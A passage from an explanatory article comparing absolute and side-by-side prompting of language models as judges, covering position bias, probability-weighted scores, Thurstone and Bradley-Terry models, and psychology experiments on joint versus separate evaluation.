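# Comparative and absolute prompting of language models as judges: when side-by-side comparison amplifies small preferences

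## How a model rates one item and how it compares two

Absolute prompting gives a language model one item, such as an answer to a question, to rate on a scale. Comparative prompting gives it two items in one prompt to compare. A model can give two answers the same rating separately and still pick one of them fairly reliably when it compares them. The comparison may have amplified a trivial preference, such as one for confident wording, or it may have revealed a real difference that the rating scale was too coarse to show. It is hard to tell which happened, and much of the difficulty comes from exactly what the model has to do and how researchers turn its output into a number.

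A *judge* is a language model that scores, compares or chooses between texts, people or outcomes. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). They wanted a cheap substitute for human raters on open-ended questions, which have no answer key for a program to check against. The uses have since multiplied, and Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, mentions ranking model outputs, filling public leaderboards, and training reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. The settings that Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) have in mind in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* include reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where the judge supplies training labels in place of human annotators. Some judges assess people, and Kondapally, Smerdon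 and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, point to hiring shortlists and content moderation, where a model's comparison may settle whose application or post gets attention first.

### One pair of answers under three prompts

Suppose someone asks why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Answer A is "The air pressure is lower there, so water turns to vapour at a lower temperature." Answer B is "There is no doubt about it: the air pressure is lower there, so water turns to vapour at a lower temperature." Both give the same physics, but B sounds more confident, and nobody has told the judge to reward confidence. Below are invented replies that a judge might give to three prompts about these answers.

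| Prompt | What the judge sees | What it has to return | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rating | One answer per run | A number from 1 to 10 | 8 for A; in a separate run, 8 for B |
| Pairwise choice with a tie option | Both answers | A, B, or C for a tie | B |
| Joint rating | Both answers | Two numbers from 1 to 10 | 7 for A, 8 for B |

Zheng and colleagues published prompts for absolute rating and for pairwise choice. Both instruct the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to give a short explanation followed by a verdict in a fixed format. The pairwise prompt also instructs the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants that wrote them.

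Without the tie option, C, pairwise choice becomes *forced choice*: the judge has to name A or B even when the two are equally good. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, offer a tie only where the human labels they check against include ties. Yagubyan, however, uses "forced choice" even though a tie is among the possible outputs. A prompt can also add options. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, try scales with two options (better or worse), three (those two plus a tie) and five, to separate "slightly better" from "significantly better".

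Joint rating is also an old format by this field's standards. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) examine a template in which the judge writes two scores on one line and then explains them. They object that the explanation cannot have informed the scores, since the model writes from left to right. Their own template puts the explanation first.

Joint rating and pairwise choice are different tasks, although researchers call both comparison, and an effect found in one may not appear in the other. A joint rating gives two scores, such as 8 and 8, 3 and 8, or 2 and 3, which show how good each item is and how far apart the items are. A pairwise choice records only the winner, so "B" is the correct reply whether B is slightly or vastly better, and whether both items are excellent or useless. Wang, Zhang and Choi call the two tasks "pairwise scoring"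 and "pairwise ranking". Kondapally and colleagues use "contrastive prompting" for a joint rating in which the model gives each of two tweets a separate set of trait scores and picks no winner. Jeong and colleagues use "pairwise" for a choice.

Some prompts also use joint rating in form but are very close to forced choice in effect. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) has a judge score two answers from 1 to 10 in quarter-point steps, tells it never to give both the same score, and then computes a win rate from the scores.

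Wang, Zhang and Choi point out that in joint rating, the second score depends on the first as well as on the two items. The judge writes one score before the other, so the first is part of the text it continues when it writes the second. To map that dependence fully, a researcher would have to insert every possible first score in turn and record how the judge then scores the second item. On a nine-point scale, that takes nine continuations for each order of the items, so Wang, Zhang and Choi use only the most likely first score.

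### From probabilities to a verdict

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then picks one. The simplest way to get a rating is to take the number it picks, which is usually the most probable one. The alternative is a *probability-weighted score*, calculated by multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding the results.

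A judge's written score can hide a small preference that its weighted score shows. Suppose the judge, rating answer A alone, puts 30% probability on a 7, 60% on an 8 and 10% on a 9. For answer B, it puts 10% on a 7, 60% on an 8 and 30% on a 9. It writes 8 both times, but the weighted scores are 7.8 and 8.2. A researcher who finds level absolute ratings but lopsided side-by-side verdicts should therefore first check whether rounding has hidden a preference that was already present when the judge rated each answer alone.

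Pairwise choice has the same problem in reverse. If the judge gives the letter B a probability of 55% and the letter A 45%, software that always takes the likelier letter will report a win for B on every run. The verdict looks certain, and only the probabilities show how close it was. Tripathi and colleagues use these probabilities in both methods. In pairwise choice, they record the model's output values for the letters A, B and C, and in absolute rating, they weight the scores from 1 to 7 by probability.

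Researchers who run a model on their own machine can read its token probabilities directly, but a commercial service may reveal only the few most likely tokens. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) handles a limit of five by keeping the tokens that are valid scores, treating every missing score as having probability zero, and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. Raw values of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) instead ran the judge 20 times at temperature 1, a setting at which the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, and estimated the distribution from the resulting scores.

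The verdict probabilities are harder to interpret when the judge writes an explanation first. They are then conditioned on that one explanation, and a second run might produce a different argument. A 99% probability for B can mean that B is clearly better, or only that the judge has just written a paragraph in favour of B.

### Order effects and running both orders

A prompt that compares two items has to put one first, and the order alone can change the model's verdict. This *order effect*, which many researchers call position bias, doesn't arise in absolute prompting because the prompt contains only one item. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It preferred whichever answer came first, and both times gave much the same reason, that the answer was more detailed.

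The usual remedy is to run the judge twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues propose a cautious rule that counts a win only when the same answer wins both times and treats anything else as a tie. They also mention that one can run the judge once per pair, assign positions at random, and rely on a large sample to average out the effect of order. With joint rating, one can average each item's two scores, as Wang, Li and colleagues do.

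When a judge compares two items in both orders, the outcome can depend on whether the results are combined before or after a verdict is read off. Suppose the judge gives B a probability of 90% in one order and 40% in the other. If each run produces its own verdict, A and B win once each and the result is a tie. If the probabilities are averaged first, B has 65% and wins. Wang, Zhang and Choi treat when to combine the results as a separate design decision.

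Researchers still run both orders with recent judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, do so when testing both consistency and bias in 21 judges, including frontier models of April 2026. Their *position flip rate* is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the items trade places. Their *position bias* is the distance between 50% and the share of wins that go to the first position. A judge that always picks the first item has a flip rate of 100% and the largest possible bias. A judge that always picks the first position on half the pairs and always the second on the other half also has a flip rate of 100%, but its bias is zero because the errors cancel. *FiRE* (2026), a paper on machine translation, reports the complement of the flip rate, "position consistency", which is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the swap. Yagubyan instead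 uses "flip rate" for the share of repeated runs on the same pair that depart from the majority verdict.

Swapping the order of the two answers about boiling water evens out any advantage of coming first, but it doesn't remove a preference for confident wording, because the wording moves with the answer.

### Three measures of amplification

*Amplification* means that the measured difference between the same two items is larger under comparative prompting than under absolute prompting. This difference can be measured in at least three ways. The *share of wins* is how often one kind of item comes out ahead. The *score gap* is the difference between two items' ratings in points on the scale, averaged when there are many pairs. The *standardised gap*, or Cohen's d, divides the mean score gap by a standard deviation, a measure of spread. Kondapally and colleagues use the standard deviation of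 the differences between paired items.

The table gives invented results for 100 pairs like the one about boiling water, each with a plain answer A and a confident answer B. It covers absolute prompting and three ways a comparison might turn out. When two scores differ, the gap is one point, except in the row with stretched scores, where it is two.

| Method | B ahead | Level | A ahead | Mean score gap | Standardised gap |
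|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute prompting | 30 | 60 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Joint rating, steadier scores | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Joint rating, stretched scores | 30 | 60 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Forced choice | 90 | 0 | 10 | none | none |

Whether comparison seems to amplify the preference for confidence depends on the measure. With steadier scores, the score gap stays the same, but the standardised gap grows by half because the differences vary less from pair to pair. B's outright wins fall from 30 to 20. B's share of wins rises from 75% to 100% if ties are left out, but stays at 60% if each tie counts as half a win. Zheng and colleagues note that one can compute win rates with or without ties, and here that choice alone determines whether the win rate shows any amplification.

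If the judge instead uses more of the scale when it sees two items together, the score gap and the spread both double, so the standardised gap does not change. Kondapally and colleagues also average the differences without their signs, so that a pair favouring A cannot cancel a pair favouring B. By that measure, the step from absolute prompting to steadier joint rating would count as a reduction, from 0.4 to 0.2.

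Forced choice yields only a share of wins, not scores. The judge must pick a winner in each of the 60 pairs with tied scores, and a preference as slight as the one between 7.8 and 8.2 could lead it to pick B every time. B would then win 90 of 100 comparisons, even though its mean score is only a fifth of a point higher. The same preference can produce both results, so a high win rate from forced choice and a small score gap from absolute prompting do not yet establish that the comparison changed the judge's assessment.

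### Why the choice of method matters

Both methods are reasonable, but each has drawbacks. Zheng and colleagues point out that absolute ratings may miss subtle differences between two particular answers and are likely to shift when the judge model changes. Comparing every pair takes many more runs. A hundred applicants need 100 absolute ratings, but they form 4,950 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders takes 9,900 runs.

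On a leaderboard, two chatbots that produced the plain and the confident answers would look almost equal by mean rating and very unequal by forced choice, even though both methods scored the same answers. In training, the effect can build on itself. A label that records only the winner leaves out how narrow the win was, so a judge's slight preference for confident wording can consistently push the next model toward it.

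When a model shortlists job applicants and gives two of them the same absolute rating, a person has to break the tie, whereas a model forced to choose between them decides on whatever happens to separate them. Jeong and colleagues give the example of an interviewer choosing between Alice and Bob for a job as a research engineer. Alice speaks more fluently, but Bob may be the stronger engineer, and an interviewer who compares them side by side may choose Alice for her fluency. Jeong and colleagues add that if the two speak equally well, seeing both at once can help show who is better suited to the job.

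## Why a small difference can become a large one: the statistics

A small preference decides more comparisons when the judge's ratings vary less. If the ratings barely change from run to run, an option rated a tenth of a point higher on average wins nearly every comparison. If they vary a lot, an option rated a full point higher on average may win only two thirds of them. An explanation of amplification therefore has to separate the size of the gap from the noise in the ratings. Psychologists worked out how to do this about a century ago, for people comparing handwriting.

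### Thurstone's law and the Bradley-Terry model

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis L. Thurstone started from the fact that someone who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions will not always prefer the same one. He concluded that the excellence a person perceives in a specimen fluctuates around a most common value, and he defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a bell curve. On each occasion the person picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment, and is not allowed to answer "equal".

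The same model works for a language model as judge. Suppose each rating is the sum of the item's quality, the judge's leaning for or against its irrelevant features, and some noise. Let D be the gap between the two items in quality and leaning together, which is the difference that would remain if one averaged a very large number of ratings. Let S be the standard deviation of the noise in each rating, and r the correlation between the noise in one item's rating and the noise in the other's. Thurstone allowed the two items to have different amounts of noise, and the law appears in that full form in *Three Psychophysical Laws*. With equal noise, the difference between the two ratings has a variance of S² + S² − 2rS². Its standard deviation is the square root of that, so the standardised gap is

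D / (S × √(2(1 − r)))

The chance that the judge picks the favoured item is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the standardised gap (the normal cumulative probability). A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 84%, and a gap of 2 gives 98%.

D is a "true" gap only in the sense that it is the judge's average view. The two answers about boiling water are equally good, so for that pair D comes entirely from the judge's leaning towards confidence.

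People who rank chatbots mostly use the 1952 Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of Thurstone's law. The model gives each item a strength, and the chance that one item beats another is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between their strengths (Brocai and Becker, 2026, *Pair Difficulty Matters*). This formula replaces the bell curve with a very similar one. A gap of 0 again gives 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%.

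In both models, a judge picks either text about equally often when the pair is close, and usually picks the same one when the pair is far apart. Brocai and Becker checked this with six judges, most of them small models, on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both presentation orders for 66% of pairs in the closest quarter and 96% in the most distant quarter. The other five judges were also more consistent on distant pairs, both on these texts and on a set of student essays.

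### Ties and rounding

Suppose a judge's underlying scores for two answers are 3.8 and 4.1 on a five-point scale, with S = 0.1 and r = 0. Absolute prompting requires whole-number scores here, and noise this small almost never moves either score past 3.5 or 4.5, so both answers get a 4 and tie. In a forced choice, D is 0.3 and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.14, so the standardised gap is 2.12 and the judge picks the second answer about 98% of the time. The underlying scores are the same under both prompts, and the results differ because only absolute prompting rounds them.

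A real judge's most likely scores can also tie when its probabilities favour one answer. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how often this happens on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is labelled "preferred". On a nine-point scale, the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs when GPT-4o was the judge and on 35% when Llama-3.1-8B was. On those tied pairs, the probability-weighted scores still favoured the preferred answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B.

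A finer scale does not reliably prevent ties. When Wang, Zhang and Choi moved from nine points to 99, the share of pairs on which GPT-4o's most likely scores tied rose slightly, to 20%. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5 used only about 20 different numbers when rating answers from 0 to 100.

Landesberg then had the same judge, GPT-5, rate the answers in 7,000 pairs separately and also compare them directly. The separate ratings tied on 59.8% of the pairs. The direct comparisons tied on only 3.9%, although the prompt allowed ties. On the 3,662 pairs where the ratings tied but the reference scores had a winner, the direct comparison nearly always picked a winner, and it was the right one 78.5% of the time. Accuracy rose from 66.3% where the reference gap was small to 94.1% where it was large. A judge picking winners at random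 would have been right about half the time, so most of the extra decisiveness here reflected real differences between the answers.

However, a forced choice reveals a judge's bias just as efficiently as it reveals a difference in quality. If the 0.3 points between 3.8 and 4.1 come entirely from confident wording, the 98% win rate accurately reflects what the judge favours but doesn't show that the winning answers are better. Eliminating ties therefore improves the measurement of D, but whether it also improves the measurement of quality depends on what D consists of.

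Yagubyan is more critical of the missing ties, concluding that forced choice can amplify "weak or nonexistent" preferences. His two judges named winners even though their mean ratings of the two sides' answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. These data fit "weak" but offer little support for "nonexistent". His significance test checks whether one side's answers scored higher across all 29 questions taken together. If a judge prefers one side on some questions and the other side on the rest, those preferences offset each other in the test, even if they are real.

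### Noise that both ratings share

Thurstone noticed that a person in a generous mood sees a little more excellence than usual in both specimens. This shared increase cancels out in the difference between the two impressions. In the formula, it appears as a positive correlation, r, between them.

A language model's strictness can vary between runs, for instance because the explanation it writes happens to start leniently. Under absolute prompting, each item gets its own run, so a lenient run raises one rating without affecting the other. In a joint rating, both scores come from the same run, so leniency can raise both.

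If D = 0.3, S = 1 and r = 0, the difference between the ratings has a standard deviation of 1.41 and the standardised gap is 0.21. If a joint rating raises r to 0.75, the standard deviation falls to 0.71 and the standardised gap doubles to 0.42. The score gap is still 0.3, so the judge is no more biased. But its bias is easier to detect, and the favoured item now comes out ahead 66% of the time instead of 58%.

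Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends comparing two models on the same questions, because whatever makes a question hard for both of them cancels out in the comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the resulting reduction in variance "free" and works through a case in which the variance falls by a third.

Some shared variation can't explain amplification, though, because it cancels even when the judge rates the answers separately. An awkward question, for example, may lower the ratings of both answers to it, but subtracting one rating from the other removes that effect. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores was between prompts, and only 26% was between answers to the same prompt. The 74% cancels in any paired difference, whether the prompting is absolute or comparative. The only additional noise that comparative prompting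 cancels is the noise specific to a single run, which both items share when the judge sees them together.

This can also make comparisons of published effect sizes misleading. If one study divides the mean gap by the spread of the raw ratings and another divides it by the spread of the paired differences, then with Landesberg's proportions the second would get a standardised gap roughly 40% larger from identical ratings.

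A direct comparison may also have a noise level unrelated to the noise in ratings. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, point out that two independent ratings have a combined noise of √2 × S, so a direct comparison is more accurate whenever its noise is lower than that. Using Qwen3-14B-Instruct to judge 1,086 pieces of creative writing that experts had scored from 1 to 5, they estimated that ranking by separate ratings was 4.5 times as noisy as comparing pairs one expert point apart.

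Under a normal curve, the two noise levels correspond to finding the better piece about 51% of the time from ratings and 55% of the time from comparison, which is a modest difference. The comparison noise also didn't stay constant. If it had, the judge would have been right on about 69% of pairs whose expert scores differed by four points. It was right on 56%, though there were only 53 such pairs.

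### Stretching the scale

When a judge sees two items together, it may spread its scores to show which one it prefers. Answers that would have received 7 and 8 alone might receive 6 and 8 together. The standardised gap, which is the gap divided by the noise, grows only if the gap widens proportionally more than the noise does. That could happen if some of the noise arises when the judge settles on a number, because spreading the scores would not increase that part of the noise.

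Thurstone knew a version of this effect from perception, where a grey patch looks darker beside a white one. He called it simultaneous contrast and expressed it as a negative r, meaning that if one specimen seems unusually fine, the other seems a little worse than it otherwise would. A negative r spreads the differences more widely in both directions, so it does not by itself favour the better item. With D = 0.3, S = 1 and r = −0.5, the standardised gap falls to 0.17. Thurstone called the difference exaggerated because he was inferring the gap from an observed win rate, and a given win rate implies a larger gap when r is negative.

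Thurstone expected contrast to be strong for lifted weights and shades of grey, and slight for complicated things such as handwriting, especially when the two items are close. If language models were similar, the stretching of differences by contrast would matter least for nearly equal essays. But this was a conjecture about people, and Thurstone said it still needed testing.

Some evidence suggests that neighbouring text changes a judge's score for an unchanged answer. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six judges rate answers from 1 to 5, with and without six other responses to the same question in view. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B tended to rate an answer higher beside correct responses and lower beside wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, which looks like contrast, and Qwen2.5-7B's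 ratings hardly changed. The analogy with joint rating is loose, because the other responses were background and received no scores, and the analysis does not track whether the rated answer agreed with them. Still, the judges differed enough that we shouldn't assume every model rates two items further apart when it sees them together.

Stretching the differences between ratings is harmless if only the ranking matters. It distorts the size of a difference if the separate ratings had the size about right, but sometimes those ratings are far too compressed. In the creative-writing data of Zhao and colleagues, the judge's separate rating rose by an average of 0.028 points for each extra point from the experts. Even after a thirtyfold stretch, that rise would be less than one point.

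### Features that are easy to compare

Comparison can also change what the judge pays attention to. If two answers match almost word for word but only one says "There is no doubt about it", that phrase stands out, whereas in a single answer it is one phrase among many. The judge can see tone and length directly, but often needs knowledge or calculation to check accuracy, and a second answer may not help with that.

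Suppose that B is one unit more confident than A, and that the judge gives each unit of confidence 0.3 points when it rates an answer alone and 0.6 points when it compares two. D then doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, although neither answer has changed. Jeong and colleagues imagine an interviewer who makes the same shift, giving fluency too much weight once two candidates sit side by side. The best evidence that people shift weight this way comes from experiments.

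Now suppose A is also better in substance, by 0.4 points. A then leads by 0.1 when each is rated alone, but B leads by 0.2 when they are compared side by side. Cancelling noise or stretching the scale cannot produce this reversal, because neither changes the sign of D. If a judge's average preference flips between the two methods, and still does so when both orders are run, the most natural explanation is a shift of weight.

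The extra weight distorts the verdict when it goes to a feature that nobody asked the judge to reward, but it can also go to a feature that matters. A proof that skips a step may look complete until the judge sees it next to one that includes the step, and extra weight on completeness would then improve the verdict.

### Telling exaggeration from steadier scores

The average size of the difference, ignoring its sign, helps to separate these explanations. The table starts from separate ratings with D = 0.3, S = 1 and r = 0, and applies one change at a time. It ignores rounding.

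| Change under joint rating | Score gap | Standard deviation of differences | Standardised gap | Favoured item ahead | Average absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 1.41 | 0.21 | 58% | 1.15 |
| Shared noise cancels (r = 0.75) | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 66% | 0.61 |
| Contrast in the noise (r = −0.5) | 0.3 | 1.73 | 0.17 | 57% | 1.40 |
| Gap and noise both double | 0.6 | 2.83 | 0.21 | 58% | 2.31 |
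| Gap doubles, noise stays the same | 0.6 | 1.41 | 0.42 | 66% | 1.23 |

Cancelling shared noise and doubling the gap give the same standardised gap and the same win rate, but different average absolute differences (last column). When noise cancels, large differences in either direction become rarer, so the average absolute difference falls towards D. When the judge widens the gap or gives more weight to confidence, the average absolute difference can rise together with the standardised gap. If both rise, noise cancellation cannot be the only cause.

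Exaggeration may still be part of the cause. A judge that doubles its scale while r rises to 0.75 produces exactly the last row of the table. The test can also miss a small exaggeration. If the noise halves and the gap grows by a fifth, the average absolute difference still falls. The score gap is therefore worth checking too, because noise cancellation doesn't change it.

Rounding can make side-by-side scoring seem to stretch a difference more than it does. Suppose two answers have underlying scores of 3.8 and 4.1. Scored alone, each receives a 4, so the measured difference is zero. If the judge gives them a 4 and a 5 when it sees them together, the difference grows to a full point, but 0.3 of that already existed and was hidden by rounding. Averaging more runs doesn't help if the judge gives both answers a 4 every time, but probability-weighted scores do help, where they are available.

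To tell stretching from a shift of weight, a researcher needs some pairs that differ in substance and others that differ only in an irrelevant feature, such as confident wording. Stretching widens the gap in both kinds of pair, while a shift of weight towards confident wording widens it only where confidence differs.

Forced choice alone allows none of this, but the joint ratings Kondapally and colleagues collected for tweets in two dialects allow the test based on average absolute differences.

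### Why a 90% win rate is compatible with any size of gap

A 90% chance of winning corresponds to a standardised gap of 1.28. With r = 0, D is then 1.8 times S. If S is 0.05 points, the favoured item is better by 0.09 points, which no ordinary rating scale would show. If S is 1 point, it is better by 1.8 points. The win rate is the same in both cases, so calculating the gap from it requires knowing the noise.

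Thurstone also made this point in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, where he criticized scales for grading handwriting, which assumed that two differences are equal if judges notice them equally often. He imagined three specimens, each harder to judge consistently than the one before. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, yet the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B. He also described the converse, in which two specimens are better than a third by the same amount. The one that judges see consistently wins perhaps 90 or 95% of its comparisons with the third, and the one they disagree about wins 70 or 80%.

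Bradley-Terry strengths have the same problem. The model converts a 90% win rate into a gap of 2.2 whether the underlying difference is 0.09 points or 1.8, so a leaderboard rating computed from wins does not measure the size of that difference.

Some evaluations record the size of a preference but discard it in the summary. For *Command A* (2025), a report on the language model of the same name, human annotators could mark one answer as slightly better or much better than another. The win rate counts both as a win and a tie as half a win. *Command A* reports that keeping the finer scale would not have changed the ranking of the models. That is a good reason to merge the categories for a ranking, but the resulting percentage no longer distinguishes slight preferences from strong ones.

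Win rates between chatbots are also noisy because a chatbot writes something different each time. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, showed human raters five pairs of summaries of the same news article, each pair with one summary from each of two models. The raters picked the same model only 46% of the time. Suppose one chatbot's answers are better than a rival's by 0.3 points on average, and the judge adds no noise of its own. If the standard deviation of each chatbot's answer quality is 1 point, the better chatbot wins 58% of comparisons. If it is 0.1 points, the better chatbot wins 98%. The better chatbot's developer could therefore raise its win rate by making its answers more uniform, without improving them on average.

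## Experiments on judging separately and together, in people and in models

Psychologists studied how judging one thing at a time differs from judging two together long before anyone used language models as judges. They call the two conditions separate and joint evaluation, which correspond to absolute prompting and joint rating. In their experiments, comparison enlarged some differences, shrank others and sometimes reversed people's preferences. Their explanation of when each effect occurs yields predictions about models.

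### Evaluability

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary, with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one (t = 7.11, highly significant). Students who saw only one offered more for the intact one, though the evidence for this difference was weak (t = 1.69, p = 0.1). The reversal between the two conditions was significant (t = 4.56).

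Hsee's explanation is that most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they know a torn cover is bad. He calls an attribute hard to evaluate if people can't tell how good a value is without something to compare it with. The cover largely determined the price when students saw only one dictionary, but seeing both let them tell that one had twice as many entries, so the number of entries also affected the price.

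In another experiment, Hsee eliminated such a reversal. He asked 202 students to price two CD changers and told them all that lower distortion means better sound. He also told some of them the range of distortion found in most players. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) report the average prices in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*.

| What students knew about distortion | How they saw the players | 0.003% distortion, 5 discs | 0.01% distortion, 20 discs |
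|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Separately | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better | Together | $228 | $204 |
| Also the range, 0.002% to 0.012% | Separately | $222 | $177 |
| Also the range, 0.002% to 0.012% | Together | $222 | $186 |

Among students who weren't told the range, those who saw only one player valued the one with more discs $44 higher, while those who saw both valued the one with better sound $24 higher. Students who knew the range preferred the better sound even when they saw only one player, and by slightly more than those who saw both. The comparison had therefore mostly given students information that one sentence could give them just as well.

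Hsee and colleagues also changed the size of the gap between ratings without showing anyone a second item. Each of 294 students rated one university applicant from 0 to 10, based on her score in an unfamiliar exam. Among students who knew nothing about the exam's scale, an applicant with 1,400 points got a rating only 0.7 higher than one with 1,100. Among students who knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the gap was 5.3. A small gap between separate ratings can therefore mean that the evaluator doesn't know the scale, rather than that they consider the difference small. A model judge given a 1-to-10 scale with no description of what a 6 means may have a similar problem.

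Comparison sometimes clearly corrects a mistake. Hsee (1998) found that when people saw only one of two dinnerware sets, they valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. The larger set included the same 24 pieces, so it should have been worth at least as much. People who saw the two sets side by side preferred the larger one.

### Distinction bias

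A person who compares two options may correctly see which is better but overestimate how much the difference will matter to someone who gets only one of them. Hsee and Zhang (2004) named this error in *Distinction Bias* and demonstrated it with 249 students, who imagined selling a book of their own poems on campus. Some students considered four sales figures together and predicted how happy they would be with each, while the others considered only one figure. The table gives their average answers on a scale from 1 to 9.

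| Copies sold | All four figures together | One figure alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Between 80 and 240 copies, happiness rose by 5.2 points among students who compared and by 0.7 among those who didn't. But between no copies and 80, it rose by 1.7 points among those who compared and by 5.0 among those who didn't. Hsee and Zhang argue that people who see a single value mostly sort it into good or bad, so any sales feel good and no sales feel bad. Comparison adds gradations within each category, but it doesn't enlarge the step from bad to good, and here it made that step smaller.

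The poem sales were imaginary, but a second experiment, with 360 students, included real experiences. Students who compared the tasks predicted that they would be happier after reading 25 positive words, such as "love", than after reading 10 (6.73 against 6.03). Students who actually read the longer list were no happier than those who read the shorter one (6.27 against 6.69). The students who compared the tasks predicted the difference between reading 10 positive and 10 negative words almost exactly (2.03 points, against 2.07 in the readers' ratings).

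The bias disappeared when students were familiar with the scale. When Hsee and Zhang replaced sales figures with grades from a professor, students who compared grades and students who saw only one gave nearly identical answers. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) later repeated two of the experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* and reproduced the bias for book sales. The *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications classes the overall outcome of these replications as mixed.

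Distinction bias matters for chatbot evaluation because a person who asks a chatbot a question usually reads one answer. If side-by-side judgements have the same bias, a judge could consistently prefer the more detailed of two answers even though someone who read only the other answer wouldn't have noticed that any detail was missing. Separate ratings might then predict readers' satisfaction better, even though they distinguish less clearly between the two answers.

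### When comparison reduces bias

Comparison can also weaken the influence of a stereotype. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, a 2012 working paper published in a journal in 2016, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman had 554 participants act as employers. The candidates had completed one round of an arithmetic or word-search task, and each employer earned $1 for every correct answer the chosen candidate gave in the next round. Employers saw each candidate's gender and first-round score, which was 9 or 10, and knew that the average score was 10. They could also take a candidate at random instead of one they were shown.

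In the arithmetic task, 65% of employers who saw only a man with a score of 9 chose him, while 44% of those who saw only a woman with a score of 10 chose her. When employers saw these two candidates together, 57% chose the woman, 3% chose the man, and the rest took the random draw. The first-round score predicted second-round performance and gender did not, so comparison led employers to rely more on the useful information.

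Bohnet and colleagues used scores close to the average because they expected stereotypes to matter most in close decisions. Their experiment therefore also shows that comparing the candidates made a small difference decisive, which in this case improved the decisions. Scores on the arithmetic task had a standard deviation of about 3 among everyone who did it, and the woman led by only a third of that. But employers who saw both candidates chose her nineteen times as often as the man.

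This evidence about bias is limited in two ways. First, when Bohnet and colleagues tested both changes in one statistical model, the increased influence of the score stayed significant but the reduced influence of the stereotype did not, although its estimated size was similar. Second, the two candidates in a joint evaluation never had the same score, so we don't know from this experiment what employers would do with a man and a woman who both scored 10, where gender is the only visible difference. Many tests of language models use such pairs.

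Bohnet and colleagues suggest that comparison may make people think more deliberately, or that a second candidate may give them more evidence against the stereotype. Evaluability connects the result more simply to the poem experiment. In both experiments, people made little use of a number when they saw it alone and gave it more weight when they could compare. Comparison increases the weight of whichever attribute it makes easier to judge, whether or not that attribute deserves it. A higher score did predict higher earnings for the employer, but 80 extra sales made little difference to the happiness of someone who knew only one sales figure.

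If evaluability applies to language models, comparison should matter most for features that come in degrees and have no familiar scale, such as slightly more confident wording or a somewhat fuller explanation, and less for features that are obviously good or bad in isolation, such as an insult. Jeong and colleagues expect models that assess several outputs at once to favour superficial qualities, as people may favour simple solutions to complex tasks. Evaluability suggests this should happen when the superficial quality is the one that comparison makes easier to judge.

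### Models rating gains and losses

In language models, the closest counterpart to the poem experiment is *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), by Marks and Vollberg. They asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The ratings measure how a model maps money onto words about feelings, and Marks and Vollberg do not treat them as evidence that it feels anything.

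The models rated outcomes under three conditions. In single evaluation, each outcome had its own prompt. In the memory condition, the model rated one outcome at a time but could see its earlier answers. In joint evaluation, the model rated a numbered list of 40 outcomes in one reply. Nine chat models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, did the single evaluation. Data for a tenth model, which was not trained as a chatbot, came from an earlier round. Only GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 went through all three conditions, with 30 simulated participants in each.

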